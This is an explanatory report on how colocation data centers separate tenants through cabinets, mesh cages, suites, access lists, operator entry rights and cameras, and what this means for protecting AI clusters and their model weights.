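# How Colocation Data Centers Separate Their Tenants, and What This Means for AI Clusters

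## How a colocation building is shared

Colocation is the business of renting out space, power and cooling in a data center to companies that bring their own computers. The company that runs the building is the operator, and each company that rents from it is a tenant. Equinix and Digital Realty, both American, are two of the largest operators. At the end of 2025, Equinix had 280 data centers in 36 countries and more than 10,500 customers. A cabinet is a lockable steel enclosure for a rack of computers. According to Equinix's annual report, 255 of its data centers held the equivalent of about 299,300 rented cabinets, an average of nearly 1,200 per building. The average customer has fewer than 30 cabinets worldwide, so a typical building must hold the machines of many unrelated companies.

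Equinix's *Private Cages*, a page of customer documentation, lists what the operator and the tenant each supply in a cage, a fenced-off area for one tenant. Equinix provides the walls, a locking door, the power circuits and a demarcation point, the panel where the operator's cabling ends and the tenant's begins. The tenant brings the servers, switches and storage, and can also bring its own cabinets, but Equinix's staff install the cabinets either way. The contract caps the cage's power, so a ten-cabinet cage capped at 45 kilovolt-amperes (a unit close to the kilowatt) has an average of 4.5 per cabinet. Equinix also sells cross-connects, which are cables between two customers in the same building, and a round-the-clock service in which its technicians install and repair a tenant's equipment on request. This service is generally called remote hands, and Equinix sells it as Smart Hands.

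Companies have long shared buildings partly because it is cheaper. Guards, gates and backup generators cost much the same whether the building holds one customer or two hundred. DrPeering, a reference site on how networks connect to each other, adds that customers tend to demand more security from a shared building than they would from their own, since they believe that together they can afford more. So a shared building may well have better guards than the tenant's own server room did. Companies also share buildings to be near their suppliers and network carriers, so that they can run a cable to them, and each new arrival makes the building more attractive to the next. AI has added a third reason, which is to get capacity sooner. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) quotes a regional director at the research firm DatacenterHawk as saying that the newer AI-focused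 cloud companies will pay extra for this.

### From a cabinet to a whole building

The smallest unit a tenant usually rents is a single cabinet with its own lock. Equinix says its cabinets for small customers are typically inside a shared, secured cage, so engineers from every other company in that cage can walk up to the cabinet door.

A private cage moves the boundary outward, giving one tenant the whole enclosure. The walls are usually steel mesh. CoreSite, another American operator, gives a range of 100 to 5,000 square feet in its *Colocation Cage*. At about 20 square feet per cabinet position, which is what Equinix allots, cages in that range would hold 5 to 250 cabinets.

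In this report, a private suite is a room with solid walls and one tenant. Poole's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* describes Equinix's suites as larger than cages, with a hand reader at the door and a camera on the entrance. CoreSite uses "suite" for a larger area that could contain many cages and private rooms, so a customer offered a suite should probably ask how many companies are inside.

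A data hall is larger than a cage. It is a room of computers with its own distribution of power and cooling, which an operator can rent out whole or divide into cages. Equinix's *Large Footprint Colocation* offers entire suites and halls to customers with AI hardware. A tenant that rents a whole hall has the room to itself but still shares the lobby, the loading dock and the building's plant. The largest option is a whole building. Morningstar's *Digital Realty Trust Inc* describes Digital Realty's offerings as running from one cabinet up to "cold shells", which are bare buildings with a power connection. A large cloud company can rent much or all of a cold shell. Digital Realty has moved away from cold shells in recent years, toward buildings where it provides more of the service itself.

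The industry splits this range into retail and wholesale colocation. Retail customers rent small units that come with a lot of service, while wholesale customers rent large blocks of power and space and run most things themselves. There is no fixed line between the two. Digital Realty sorts its leases at one megawatt. Equinix (2026) uses different units for each, reporting its new capacity for 2025 as 23,250 retail cabinets plus more than 90 megawatts of xScale, its line of data centers for hyperscale companies (very large cloud and internet companies). ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024) notes that a single colocation site may offer retail space, wholesale space or both, so a cloud company with its own hall and a dentist chain with one cabinet can be in the same building.

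### From the street to the rack

Suppose an engineer has to replace a failed part in her company's cage at an Equinix site. An administrator at her company first books the visit in Equinix's customer portal, and the engineer receives a QR code by email or text message.

Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2023* (2023) lists five barriers between a visitor and customer equipment at every Equinix site. The first is the front door to the security lobby, though some sites have a fence or gate before it. According to Equinix's *Visiting an IBX* (IBX is the company's name for its shared buildings), the engineer calls security on an intercom, and the guards will not admit her to the lobby more than an hour before her slot. The second barrier is the security desk. She scans her code at a kiosk, shows a government photo ID that matches the booking, and signs an access form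 if she has not done so online. According to *Entering and Exiting an IBX*, a regular contact also gives a biometric scan and a photograph on the first visit. The engineer leaves the desk with either an access card or an escort.

The third barrier is the mantrap, a small vestibule with a door at each end, where the second door opens only after another check. The fourth is the door to the colocation floor. She then walks past other companies' cages to the fifth, the gate of her own cage. Equinix's *3 Ways High-Performance Data Centers Mitigate Risk* (2025) describes biometric readers at both the floor door and the cage gate. Inside the cage, she may also have to unlock a cabinet door, depending on what her company ordered.

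Other operators' checks differ more in their details than in their order. EdgeConneX gives visitors a permanent PIN for the front entry and can text them a second PIN, which expires after 60 seconds, for the mantrap. At CoreSite, security staff weigh the items people carry in and out.

Equinix's *IBX Cleaning and Waste Removal Services* makes Equinix responsible for cleaning the common areas and the tenant responsible for its "contracted space", meaning its cabinet, cage, suite or hall. So on the engineer's route, only the area behind the last gate is her company's. All tenants share the lobby, kitchen, restrooms, corridors, loading bay and unpacking area. The equipment in the meet-me room, where carriers and tenants physically connect to each other, also serves many companies, but tenants cannot enter the room freely. EdgeConneX admits visitors to it only with an escort.

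Most of the five barriers are much weaker against another tenant's engineer than against a stranger, because the engineer has a legitimate booking that gets her through the lobby, desk and mantrap. The floor door may be a little more selective, because CoreSite programs each badge for the relevant areas only, which can keep a tenant of one hall out of another. Within a hall, the cage gate separates one company from the next. A company with one cabinet in a shared cage relies on its cabinet lock, because its neighbors can open the cage gate too.

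### The companies between an AI developer and the floor

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips on a network fast enough for them to train or run a model as one machine. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model without paying to train it. Shah and Feldman (2026) count weights among the most important assets that data centers now hold, in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an article on the national-security site Lawfare. Chips need the weights in memory to run the model, so a cluster that runs a model has a copy of its weights on the premises. Clusters have become a big part of the colocation business. Equinix attributed about 60 percent of its largest deals in the last quarter of 2025 to AI workloads, and it now designs new buildings for twice the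 power and cooling of earlier ones.

The developer that trained the model often doesn't deal directly with the company that runs the building. It may rent computing from a cloud provider that owns the chips and rents a hall from a colocation operator. The operator may in turn rent the building. Equinix, for example, lists both leased and owned sites in London, Frankfurt, Singapore, Silicon Valley and many other places, and it counts buildings on land held under a long-term ground lease as owned. Most of its xScale sites belong to joint ventures with outside investors.

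Resellers can add another company between the building's operator and the customer. Cyberlink, a Swiss provider, publishes its own instructions for checking in at Equinix's reception, *Equinix access (using the Equinix app)*, presumably because its customers' machines are there. Contractors work at every level. EdgeConneX, for instance, reserves all cabling between tenants for itself or an agent it assigns. Shah and Feldman write that short-term local contractors often do routine server swaps, which is plausible, but they give no figures on how often.

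The chain is shorter when a developer buys its own chips and rents the hall directly, which removes the cloud provider, or builds its own data center, which removes the operator as well. In the longer chain, the operator's customer is the cloud provider, whose administrator decides who gets a QR code. The developer may have no contract with the company whose guards check the code. A developer that wants a say in who comes near the machines has to get it through its agreement with the cloud provider.

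### Colocation's share of the world's data centers

According to Shah and Feldman, over 90 percent of the world's public data centers are colocation sites, yet colocation accounts for only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The two figures almost certainly come from two research firms that count different things.

The 90 percent figure matches a July 2024 forecast by ABI Research that the world would have 6,111 public data centers by the end of 2025, of which 5,544 (90.7 percent) would be colocation sites. ABI's "public" category includes only colocation and hyperscale sites, so it excludes a bank's or a university's own data center. The forecast also counts every site equally, whatever its size. In a separate ABI ranking of American data centers, Equinix has 91 sites with 995 megawatts of active capacity and Meta has 63 sites with 1.5 gigawatts, so the average Meta site has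 more than twice the capacity.

The forecast is also out of date. ABI Research's *Number of Colocation Data Centers by Region, 2026-2035* (2026) starts from 3,874 colocation sites, 30 percent below the earlier number. With the old forecast's 567 hyperscale sites, colocation's share would drop to about 87 percent. Another firm, Synergy Research Group, counts 1,360 hyperscale data centers, which would put the share nearer three quarters. That estimate is rough because some of Synergy's 1,360 are in leased buildings that ABI may already count as colocation. It still seems safe to say that colocation accounts for most public sites, but not that it accounts for over 90 percent.

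The one-fifth figure matches Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. Synergy estimates that at the end of 2025, hyperscale companies accounted for 48 percent of the world's data center capacity, companies' own on-premise data centers for 32 percent, and "non-hyperscale colocation" for 20 percent. The last figure excludes space rented by hyperscale companies, which are among the biggest renters, because Synergy counts that space as hyperscale. A little over 40 percent of hyperscale capacity is in leased facilities, which is another 19 or 20 percent of the world total. In total, about two fifths of the world's capacity is in space that its user rents.

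DatacenterHawk finds more leasing than Synergy does. According to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), a Greek report on DatacenterHawk's figures for the third quarter of 2026, hyperscale companies lease 52 gigawatts, or 57 percent of their total, and own 39. The difference from Synergy is probably due to timing, since DatacenterHawk's colocation total includes space leased before construction is finished.

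The one-fifth figure is an especially poor guide for AI. InfoCom's *Στις ΗΠΑ βρίσκονται πλέον 15 από τις 20 μεγαλύτερες αγορές* (2026) reports that Synergy's list of 21 hyperscale companies includes ByteDance and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips. The one-fifth figure therefore excludes a CoreWeave cluster in a rented hall, even though CoreWeave is exactly the sort of tenant that Shah and Feldman have in mind. The two-fifths figure is a more accurate measure of rented space, but it counts a company that leases an entire building the same way as a company with one cabinet in a shared cage.

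## Cabinets, mesh cages and walled suites as barriers

Tenants in a shared hall usually share its air, so most of the steel barriers between them have holes to let it through. The holes are smaller in cabinet doors than in cage walls. A private suite has solid walls, so the operator has to cool it and protect it from fire separately.

### Cabinets

The cabinets described in Equinix's *Secure Cabinet* lock at the front and back. The ready-made model for the Americas is 24 inches wide and 79 inches tall, according to Equinix's *Secure Cabinet Express*. Its doors are perforated, with 80 percent of their area open, so cool air can enter at the front and warm air can leave at the back. The model for Asia has honeycomb doors instead. Cables enter through openings in the roof, where brushes close the gaps around the cables.

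The holes in cabinet doors are generally a few millimeters across, though Equinix doesn't give the size of its own. They are too small for a finger, so a locked cabinet keeps a passer-by from pressing a button or plugging something in. But someone standing close to the door can see the status lights and often make out what kind of equipment is inside.

The cables and power connections that feed a cabinet are outside it. In *Shared cabinet "security"*, Sean (2016), an employee of a colocation company, told a mailing list of network operators that people in the company's open areas could reach the overhead power boxes and data cables as well as the cabinets.

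A tenant with a private cage may have no cabinet doors. Equinix supplies its cage customers with open or closed cabinets, with or without side panels, and NEXTDC, an Australian operator, tells customers they can use open racks. Open racks are easier to work on, but they leave the cage wall as the only barrier between the machines and the aisle.

### What cage walls are made of

Most of Equinix's cage walls are steel mesh with 2-inch (50 mm) openings and wire 0.15 inch (3.75 mm) thick, but some cages have hard walls. Equinix allots 20 square feet per cabinet, including the aisle space in front and behind. A cabinet 2 feet wide and 4 feet deep takes up 8 square feet, so a single row of cabinets would have an aisle of roughly 3 feet on each side. This distance matters because mesh keeps people away from the equipment but doesn't seal it off. The cabinets at the ends of a row may stand much closer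 to the mesh.

Digital Realty's *Cages* advertises shared and private cages without naming a wall material, and its 2019 brochure, *Global Colocation Portfolio*, gives only a minimum size of 100 square feet. However, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplies customers with computers inside Digital Realty's buildings, names the cage maker in its service description as WireCrafters, an American company. A brochure from WireCrafters (2024) gives its standard mesh as 2 inches by 1 inch in 10-gauge wire, about 0.135 inch thick. So a typical HPE cage at Digital Realty probably has openings half the size of Equinix's and slightly thinner wire, unless the customer orders something else.

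The 2-by-1-inch mesh seems to be the American default. *Wire Cage Enclosures*, from rival maker Chatsworth Products, specifies the same mesh and gauge, and Southwest Solutions' *Data Center Cages* lists the mesh as standard. Southwest Solutions also offers half-inch and three-quarter-inch mesh, sheet metal and clear polycarbonate. Some colocation customers buy the finer mesh. WireCrafters' *Designed to Protect Expanding Data Infrastructure* describes a 66-by-42-foot cage of half-inch, 12-gauge wire mesh at a Texas colocation site. At Equinix's allotment of floor space per cabinet, a cage that size would hold nearly 140 cabinets.

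NEXTDC uses perforated steel panels 2 mm thick where the American companies use wire. It describes them as "35mm perforated", which is presumably the size of the holes but could be their spacing. It also sells vision blocking for customers who don't want others to see their equipment.

### What passes through the mesh

About 86 percent of Equinix's 2-inch mesh is open, whether "2-inch" measures the clear gap between wires or the distance between their centers. If it is the gap, the pattern repeats every 2.15 inches and the open fraction is (2 ÷ 2.15)², or 86.5 percent. If it is the distance between centers, the gap is 1.85 inches and the open fraction is (1.85 ÷ 2)², or 85.6 percent. The same calculation gives about 82 percent for 2-by-1-inch mesh in 10-gauge wire and about 65 percent for half-inch mesh in 12-gauge wire.

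Frames and posts reduce these figures for the wall as a whole. Chatsworth's panels have a steel frame 1¼ inches wide, and a frame that wide would bring a five-foot-square panel of Equinix's mesh down to about 79 percent. That is within the 60 to 80 percent that *Data Center Cage Design*, a guide from the American cage installer MH-USA, gives for standard wire panels.

MH-USA's *Wire Mesh Security Cages for Data Centers* recommends openings of 2 inches by 1 inch or smaller to prevent people from reaching through to the equipment. Equinix's 2-inch openings have twice that area. Most adults probably couldn't fit a whole hand through one, and the aisle inside the cage would usually put the machines out of reach anyway. However, small objects pass through easily, including the smallest solid-state drives, which are about 22 mm wide.

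NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, warns in *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks owners* that people could avoid security checks by passing material out of a secure area through an air duct too small to crawl through. It recommends covering such ducts with mesh. By that reasoning, a cage wall with 2-inch openings is a weak barrier against an insider who wants to hand something small to a person in the aisle.

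Mesh blocks almost none of the view. Anyone in the aisle can count a neighbor's cabinets and may be able to read the labels on its equipment. *The data hall*, guidance from CPNI (NPSA's predecessor), advises tenants to keep their names off racks, rooms and uniforms, and to use coded labels. HPE's terms bar customers from photographing any part of a Digital Realty site, though site staff may photograph a customer's own cage on request. This should make it harder to record what is behind the mesh, but visitors can still remember what they see.

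Some tenants need more than a ban on photographs. Customers with high security needs may require opaque walls, according to *What Your Cage Says About Your Company*, a vendor-written article in Data Center Frontier. Sheet metal and clear polycarbonate both block small objects and air, but only sheet metal also blocks sight.

Sound passes through the mesh too, and so do many radio signals. Metal mesh blocks radio well only if its holes are much smaller than the wavelength. By a common rule of thumb, mesh with holes of width *d* weakens a wave of length *λ* by 20 log₁₀(*λ*/2*d*) decibels, and has no effect once *λ* is shorter than 2*d*. Wi-Fi at 2.4 gigahertz has a wavelength of 125 mm, so mesh with 50 mm holes weakens it by about 2 decibels, which removes a little over a third of its power. Wi-Fi at 5 gigahertz has a wavelength of 60 mm and is not weakened.

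Half-inch mesh would block much more by this formula, reducing the 2.4-gigahertz signal by about 14 decibels, to 4 percent of its power. But the formula assumes that the signal has to pass through the mesh, and in a cage with no roof it can escape over the walls. A tenant that needs to contain radio emissions has to buy a shielded enclosure, with treated doors and cable entries, rather than a cage with finer mesh.

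### Above and below the wall

Many data halls have a raised floor, made of removable tiles on short legs above the concrete slab. Operators run cables through the space underneath, and often cold air as well. Some halls also have a false ceiling, with space above it for pipes, cables or warm air returning to the cooling units. Unless someone builds a partition, both spaces continue under and over every cage.

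HPE offers its cages in two heights. The shorter runs from the raised floor to the false ceiling, which leaves the spaces below the floor and above the ceiling open to neighboring tenants, even though the wall looks complete from the hall. The taller runs from concrete slab to concrete slab, which closes the routes over and under the cage.

A slab-to-slab wall also protects some of the tenant's power supply. According to HPE, the operator installs the power plugs under the raised floor, at the cabinet or elsewhere in the customer's space. The shorter wall doesn't enclose these plugs. The problem is smaller in a hall without a raised floor, where power and cables come from overhead. Equinix puts its sockets above the cabinet in some buildings and under the floor in others.

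WireCrafters treats the floor as the hardest part of a cage to secure. Its usual server cage has four walls and a roof but no floor, and the company acknowledges in *Data Center Security* that this may not be enough. It therefore installs partitions about 12 inches high under the floor, following the outline of the cage above. A customer who already has a cage could ask for just these partitions.

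The top of a cage is often open as well. Chatsworth stacks its panels into walls 8, 10 or 12 feet high, which may not reach the hall's ceiling. MH-USA's *Data Center Security Cages & Server Room Enclosures* describes open-top cages as common where staff need to reach the overhead cable trays. It recommends a mesh roof for the highest security and notes that some compliance rules require one. Sean's employer offered a ceiling as an option for customers worried about someone climbing in. Equinix lists mesh or hard walls "on all four sides" as a standard feature of its private cages and doesn't mention a roof, although it sells extra security as custom work. A tenant that wants its cage closed at the top and bottom should probably have the contract specify both.

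Even a slab-to-slab wall has openings, because pipes and cables have to cross it. MH-USA's design guide recommends planning the openings in advance, and most cages come with openings cut for the cable trays. WireCrafters' *Custom Server Cage Solution for a Multi-Tenant Data Center* describes a St. Louis data center where the company cut its panels to fit around existing ceiling pipes. CPNI suggests that tenants ask for grilles where air equipment and cable runs enter their space. A close-fitting cutout may matter more than the choice between standard meshes.

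### Why most walls are mesh

Cages are made of mesh mainly to let air through. A hall's cooling units serve the whole room, and an operator can put up a mesh cage without redesigning the cooling. A solid wall in the same place could cut some machines off from the cold air or trap warm air around them. Chatsworth and WireCrafters both advertise the airflow through their mesh.

Enclosures also affect fire protection. Many data halls use a clean agent, a gas that puts out fires without wetting the computers, that must reach a certain concentration throughout the protected space. Others use sprinklers, whose spray has to reach the fire. MH-USA considers its mesh open enough for the gas to spread through, and uses mesh for cage roofs for the same reason. A solid-walled enclosure is effectively a new room, so engineers have to work out how much gas it needs and where to put the detectors and nozzles.

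Operators also like to see into the cages. CoreSite advertises visibility as a security benefit because it makes activity inside easier to monitor. Equinix has a camera inside each cage pointed at the door, and guards and aisle cameras can see activity elsewhere in the cage through the mesh. Neighboring tenants can see in too. Vision blocking also blocks the operator's view, so a tenant that orders it should consider asking for more cameras inside. NEXTDC offers both.

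Mesh is also cheap and quick to change. Chatsworth calls its cages a "simple, economical way" to partition space, and MH-USA's *Data Center Security Cage* says that a cage is faster to deploy than a hard-walled room. WireCrafters adds that data center layouts often change and that its panels can adapt with little disruption. The Data Center Frontier article argues instead that wire cages may be difficult or impossible to modify and that custom steel enclosures can cost less over time. All of these claims come from companies with a commercial interest. Still, standard panels that bolt together are probably easier to move than a wall with its own ducts and fire equipment, and operators' widespread use of mesh suggests that they find it economical.

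Operators' descriptions of suites show that spaces with solid walls need their own cooling and safety systems. Digital Realty's *Private Room* describes a "data center within a data center" with its own power distribution, mechanical cooling, and fire detection and suppression. The Japanese company NTT fits out its suites with cooling and safety systems in advance, according to its *Dedicated Cages and Suites*. The European operator Colt sizes each suite by its cooling capacity, according to its *Cage Colocation*, but sells these fully enclosed suites as cages, so a product's name doesn't reliably show what kind of walls it has.

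The cost difference between walled suites and mesh cages may be smaller for liquid-cooled AI clusters than for servers cooled entirely by air, because solid walls block airflow but don't get in the way of pipes. Liquid carries away much of the heat in many new AI clusters, though a walled suite would still need some air cooling and its own fire protection.

A suite with its own cooling units and fire systems can also bring in more maintenance technicians. CPNI recommends keeping building equipment outside the data hall so that technicians have less reason to enter. When a suite's cooling units are inside its walls, technicians have to enter to service them, which removes some of the privacy the walls were meant to provide.

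### Cabinet, cage and suite compared

The table assumes that the doors are locked and that the tenant has ordered no extra protection.

| | Cabinet | Mesh cage | Private suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual access | Stops people from touching the equipment, but not the cables outside | Stops people at the wall, though the top and the space under the floor may be open | Stops people at the wall |
| Forced entry | Some delay, with no published rating for standard models | Some delay, with no published rating for standard mesh | Depends on the construction; rated enclosures exist |
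| Viewing | Partly obscures the equipment | Almost no protection | Blocks the view, unless there are windows |
| Objects passed through | Stops all but very thin items | Stops large items only | Stops them except at ducts and cable openings |
| Emissions | Heat and sound escape; the steel weakens some radio signals | Heat, sound and most radio signals escape | Muffles sound; radio depends on the wall material and any shielding |

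A tenant can put closed cabinets inside a mesh cage. The cabinet doors block much of what the mesh lets through, including hands and small objects, while the mesh keeps strangers away from the doors. Sound and radio signals still escape, and the number and layout of the cabinets remain visible from the aisle.

### How long a wall would hold

Laboratories rate barriers by how long they withstand a person with a given set of tools. Under the British standard LPS 1175, a rating of 1 means 60 seconds and a rating of 2 means three minutes, as External Works Index's *High-security fencing for data centres* reports for one maker's fences. Ratings of 3 and 4 mean five and ten minutes against heavier tools.

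None of the operators discussed here publishes such a rating for its standard cage mesh. Equinix gives the size of the openings and the thickness of the wire, and NEXTDC gives the thickness of its panels. The makers' specifications for ordinary mesh don't include a rating either. WireCrafters claims that "security is guaranteed" because all of the hardware is on the inside of the cage. This should keep someone in the aisle from unbolting a panel, but it doesn't show how long the panel would withstand an attack. MH-USA notes that thicker wire resists cutting better, so Equinix's mesh should be slightly harder to cut than 10-gauge mesh, but MH-USA doesn't say how long cutting through either would take.

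Mesh cages can be built to earn a rating. Technocover's *Mesh Cages* advertises cages certified to LPS 1175 at ratings 3 and 4, with free airflow and full visibility. One model rated 4 has four walls, security gates and a roof, and the company suggests it for transformers, hazardous chemicals and sensitive equipment. So an operator could buy tested mesh if its customers asked for it and were willing to pay.

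At least one operator sells cages rated for resistance to break-ins. STACK Infrastructure (2021), then called DigiPlex, announced cages in Stockholm that met Resistance Class 4 of the European standard EN 1627, which requires them to withstand a break-in attempt for ten minutes. A Swedish institute tested the design, and the company says it lasted longer than required. The enclosure also has its own generator, power feed, battery backup and cooling, so it is closer to a walled suite than to an ordinary cage. The company's commercial chief said that not every client needs one.

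A delay is useful only if someone notices the attack and arrives before it succeeds. If a wall is rated to resist attack for ten minutes, the tenant can ask whether the guards reliably arrive sooner than that. Unrated mesh has no tested time to compare with the guards' response. A tenant that wants a stronger wall will usually need permission. For example, HPE's customers at Digital Realty can alter their space only with HPE's written approval and on any terms Digital Realty sets.

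The tenant should also check that the rating applies to the cage as built. Technocover's certificate covers a structure with walls, gates and a roof. If an operator installed the same panels on a raised floor and left the space below open, the certificate wouldn't cover entry from below the floor.

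## Who may enter a tenant's space

Almost everyone who enters a cage uses its gate, which opens with a card, key or fingerprint. The tenant decides which of its employees and vendors can open the gate, and the operator decides which of its own staff can. The operator usually keeps a way in even if the tenant installs its own lock.

### Getting on the list

An employee who often visits an Equinix site can get a permanent badge once her company's administrator gives her access in the customer portal. A repair engineer who comes for a single job needs a work visit ticket from the administrator instead. If he gets a card rather than an escort, Equinix clears the card when he returns it.

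Guests need less paperwork. A badge holder with permission to bring guests can sign in up to five at a time at the lobby kiosk. Each guest gets a name badge that doesn't open any doors. The administrator decides which employees may bring guests but doesn't have to approve each guest, so one employee could bring in five people whom nobody else at the company has vetted.

CoreSite's *Access Policies & Rules* require an administrator to authorize a visitor at least 48 hours ahead and limit temporary access to 90 days. According to Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report*, an independent audit of its security controls at 18 German sites in 2023, someone on the tenant's contact list approves badges for the tenant's people, while Digital Realty's site managers or engineers approve badges for the company's staff and contractors.

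Equinix cuts off a person's access after 365 days without a check-in, and CoreSite deactivates a badge after 90 days without use. An employee who leaves her company could keep a working Equinix badge for up to a year after her last visit, unless the tenant's administrator removes her. CoreSite's shorter limit offers only limited protection, because its guards will reactivate a lapsed badge for anyone who is still authorized, including a former employee whom the tenant never took off its list. At Equinix, she would have to ask the tenant's administrator to restore her access. CoreSite recommends that tenants check their lists every quarter, which deals with the problem at either data center company.

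### The doors before the cage

The access readers between the lobby and the cage record entries accurately only if everyone uses their own credentials. CoreSite bans tailgating, or following someone through a door before the system resets, and both people can lose their access for it. Under 365 Data Centers' *Policies & Procedures*, a person who walks in behind a colleague without presenting a badge may later find that the badge has expired from lack of use. At Digital Realty's German sites, the system alerts the guards if someone holds a door open too long or opens it with a master key.

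Guard coverage varies by building. CoreSite offers round-the-clock security in all of its markets but not in all of its buildings. At one Los Angeles site, visitors also need a card from GI Partners, which controls access to the building that houses CoreSite's data center. EdgeConneX may have visitors confirm their identity with its network operations center before letting them in.

Equinix uses outside vendors and partners to help run its buildings, so the person at the security desk may work for another company. Equinix says its security personnel undergo background and criminal checks, and that it periodically tests its sites with unannounced intrusion attempts.

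### The cage gate

Under Equinix's general terms with Transport for London (Equinix, 2020), a reader on the door of a private cage restricts entry to authorized personnel. CoreSite supplies a physical key for a locking cage or cabinet. A key is simpler than a reader, but an ordinary lock keeps no record of who opened it.

Equinix offers stronger controls only by custom order. According to its *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments*, Equinix reviews each request and typically attaches conditions to its approval. One option is dual-factor authentication, which requires two proofs of identity, such as a card and a fingerprint, so a stolen card is useless by itself.

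A tenant can also order a two-person rule, under which the gate opens only if two people with access present their credentials within a set time of each other. Before Equinix installs this, the tenant has to request a "cage restriction", presumably a standing instruction about who may enter and how. The rule makes it harder for a single dishonest employee to get in, but it only controls the opening of the gate. One of the two could leave a minute later, and the other would be alone with the machines. A tenant that wants two people present the whole time also needs a way to know when each of them leaves.

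Exit readers can help with this. They go on the inside of the cage, and Equinix offers two versions:

- A procedural exit reader records people who present their cards on the way out. It doesn't control the lock, so anyone can leave without using it.
- A functional exit reader controls the way out, so people have to use it to leave.

The difference matters in a fire, because people can walk straight out past a procedural reader, but a functional one could trap someone who had lost a card or was inside when the reader failed. Equinix therefore requires emergency exit devices inside the cage and a fire relay, a switch that connects the lock to the building's fire system. The local authority that enforces the fire code decides what is necessary. A functional reader should produce a more complete log than a procedural one, since nobody can forget to use it in normal conditions, but it can't be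 relied on to keep an intruder inside.

### When the tenant fits its own lock

A tenant that doesn't want to depend entirely on Equinix's reader and list can add its own reader, but that reader must not open the gate independently or override Equinix's system. The tenant's reader can either just record who enters or work together with Equinix's reader, so that the gate needs approval from both. Equinix's site team has to make any connection to the door hardware.

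The tenant must also give Equinix two cards. Equinix doesn't allow tenant-managed biometric readers in this arrangement, probably because staff on different shifts can share a card but not a fingerprint. Equinix can therefore still get past the tenant's reader, but the tenant gets an independent record of when someone used one of the two cards. The tenant would probably have to ask Equinix who was carrying it.

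The second reader does protect against mistakes in Equinix's list. If the gate requires approval from both systems, a person Equinix adds by accident still can't get in without a card that the tenant's system accepts.

A tenant can go further and have all of Equinix's own access control devices removed from the cage, leaving only the tenant's system. The tenant then becomes responsible for everyone who enters and for any consequences of delayed entry. Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency. The tenant should probably ask what counts as an emergency, who decides, and how soon afterward Equinix would tell it about the entry.

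### The operator's right to enter

Other operators write broader rights of entry into their contracts. 365 Data Centers notes that it may need to enter a customer's space to install or maintain equipment that supports the building. Smith and Mernin (2023), in *Factors to Consider When Structuring Data Center Contracts*, write that a key consideration is how much the contract restricts the provider's access. They also explain that a customer with a lease generally has more legal protection for its space than one with a services agreement. Equinix calls its cages "licensed space", which suggests that its customers don't usually have a lease.

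A lease can still let the landlord enter for many reasons. Telx's *Master Datacenter Lease* (2011) covers three rooms in a Dallas building that belonged to an affiliate of Digital Realty. With reasonable notice, the landlord may enter to inspect, clean or repair the space, to show it to possible buyers, tenants or lenders, or for any other purpose it considers reasonable. The landlord also keeps a key to every door. Telx may install its own security system if the landlord approves the plans, but it must give the landlord copies of all codes and cards.

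The lease also requires the landlord to follow Telx's security procedures, except in an emergency, provided that Telx has sent them in writing and they don't interfere with the landlord's work or make it more expensive. Telx could presumably require the landlord's staff to sign in or to be accompanied by a Telx employee. Other tenants could ask for a similar clause.

Telx's lease excludes a 1,008-square-foot cage inside one of the three rooms, and whoever occupies the cage may walk through Telx's space to reach it. A company that rents a whole room should check for such exceptions.

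The lease is 15 years old, and Digital Realty's newer contracts may be different. In 2023, the company's policy at its German sites was to use master keys only in emergencies, and only security, engineering and site management staff could get them. The *Badge Use Policy* of EdgeCore, another operator, allows personnel into a tenant's space only if their own badge gives them access or they have an approved escort. An operator can usually change its own policy more easily than a contract, so a tenant that cares about such a limit should try to get it into the contract.

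### Remote hands

Operator staff probably enter cages most often at the tenant's request. Equinix's *About Smart Hands* lists tasks such as looking at a machine and describing it, restarting servers, taking photographs, swapping backup tapes and replacing memory or disk drives. Digital Realty's *Hands & Eyes* covers many of the same jobs. In its 2019 brochure, the company offered remote hands at all the sites it listed, with response times of two to six hours depending on the site and the time of day.

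Equinix's terms with Transport for London limit Smart Hands to visual and physical support, with no access to the customer's data. But a technician who replaces a disk drive is holding a device that contains that data, and whether he could read it depends mostly on whether the tenant encrypted the drive. The tenant can also choose which jobs to give the data center's technicians, for example by asking them to check a cable but sending its own employee to replace a drive.

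According to Equinix's *Smart Hands FAQs*, one technician handles most requests, and Equinix charges for each technician's time. A tenant with a two-person rule may therefore need to pay for a second technician or send an employee to meet the first, which makes a ten-minute job much more expensive.

### Cabinets in shared cages

A tenant with a single cabinet in a shared cage has fewer options. Equinix's ready-made cabinet, the Secure Cabinet Express, comes with a combination lock that customers can't replace with another type. For its other cabinets, Equinix can supply a reader that requires both a card and a PIN, by custom order. Tenants can install their own access control in a private cage if Equinix approves, but not on a cabinet in a shared space.

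The card-and-PIN reader is better than a combination lock. People can share a combination, and the tenant should change it whenever someone who knows it leaves. With the reader, the tenant can have one person's card canceled without affecting anyone else, and the system can record whose card opened the door.

Equinix's cameras in shared spaces cover the entry points and aisles, so they may show that someone stopped at a cabinet without showing what the person did there. A tenant can order a camera inside the cabinet that points straight down and captures anyone who opens it. The camera takes up the top four rack units (each 1.75 inches high), or almost a tenth of a 42-unit cabinet.

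### Cameras and logs

Equinix owns the standard camera inside a private cage, runs it around the clock and stores the recordings for as long as the building's retention rules require. The tenant can order more Equinix cameras to cover the rows, particular cabinets or the demarcation panel. It can't buy its own cameras and have Equinix record their footage, because Equinix only manages cameras it supplied.

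A tenant that wants to control its footage can ask to install and run its own cameras. These may show only the tenant's space, and the tenant can't use their microphones or speakers. The limits protect the neighbors, since a camera in a mesh cage could otherwise film the next company's machines through the wall. The tenant can also pay to have Equinix's standard camera moved outside the cage. This would suit a company that doesn't want the operator filming its equipment, but it would give the operator a worse view of anyone who gets in.

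Tenants can't always see the operator's access records. CoreSite's customers can look up who entered their own space and when, but only a customer that rents an entire computer room can get the history for that room. A company with one cabinet therefore can't use the log to find out who else was in the room. Equinix offers reports on cage access through its Smart Hands service. At its German sites, Digital Realty shares access logs and video with customers only when an investigation requires it. It keeps the video for at least 90 days, so the video may be gone if a tenant discovers a problem four months later.

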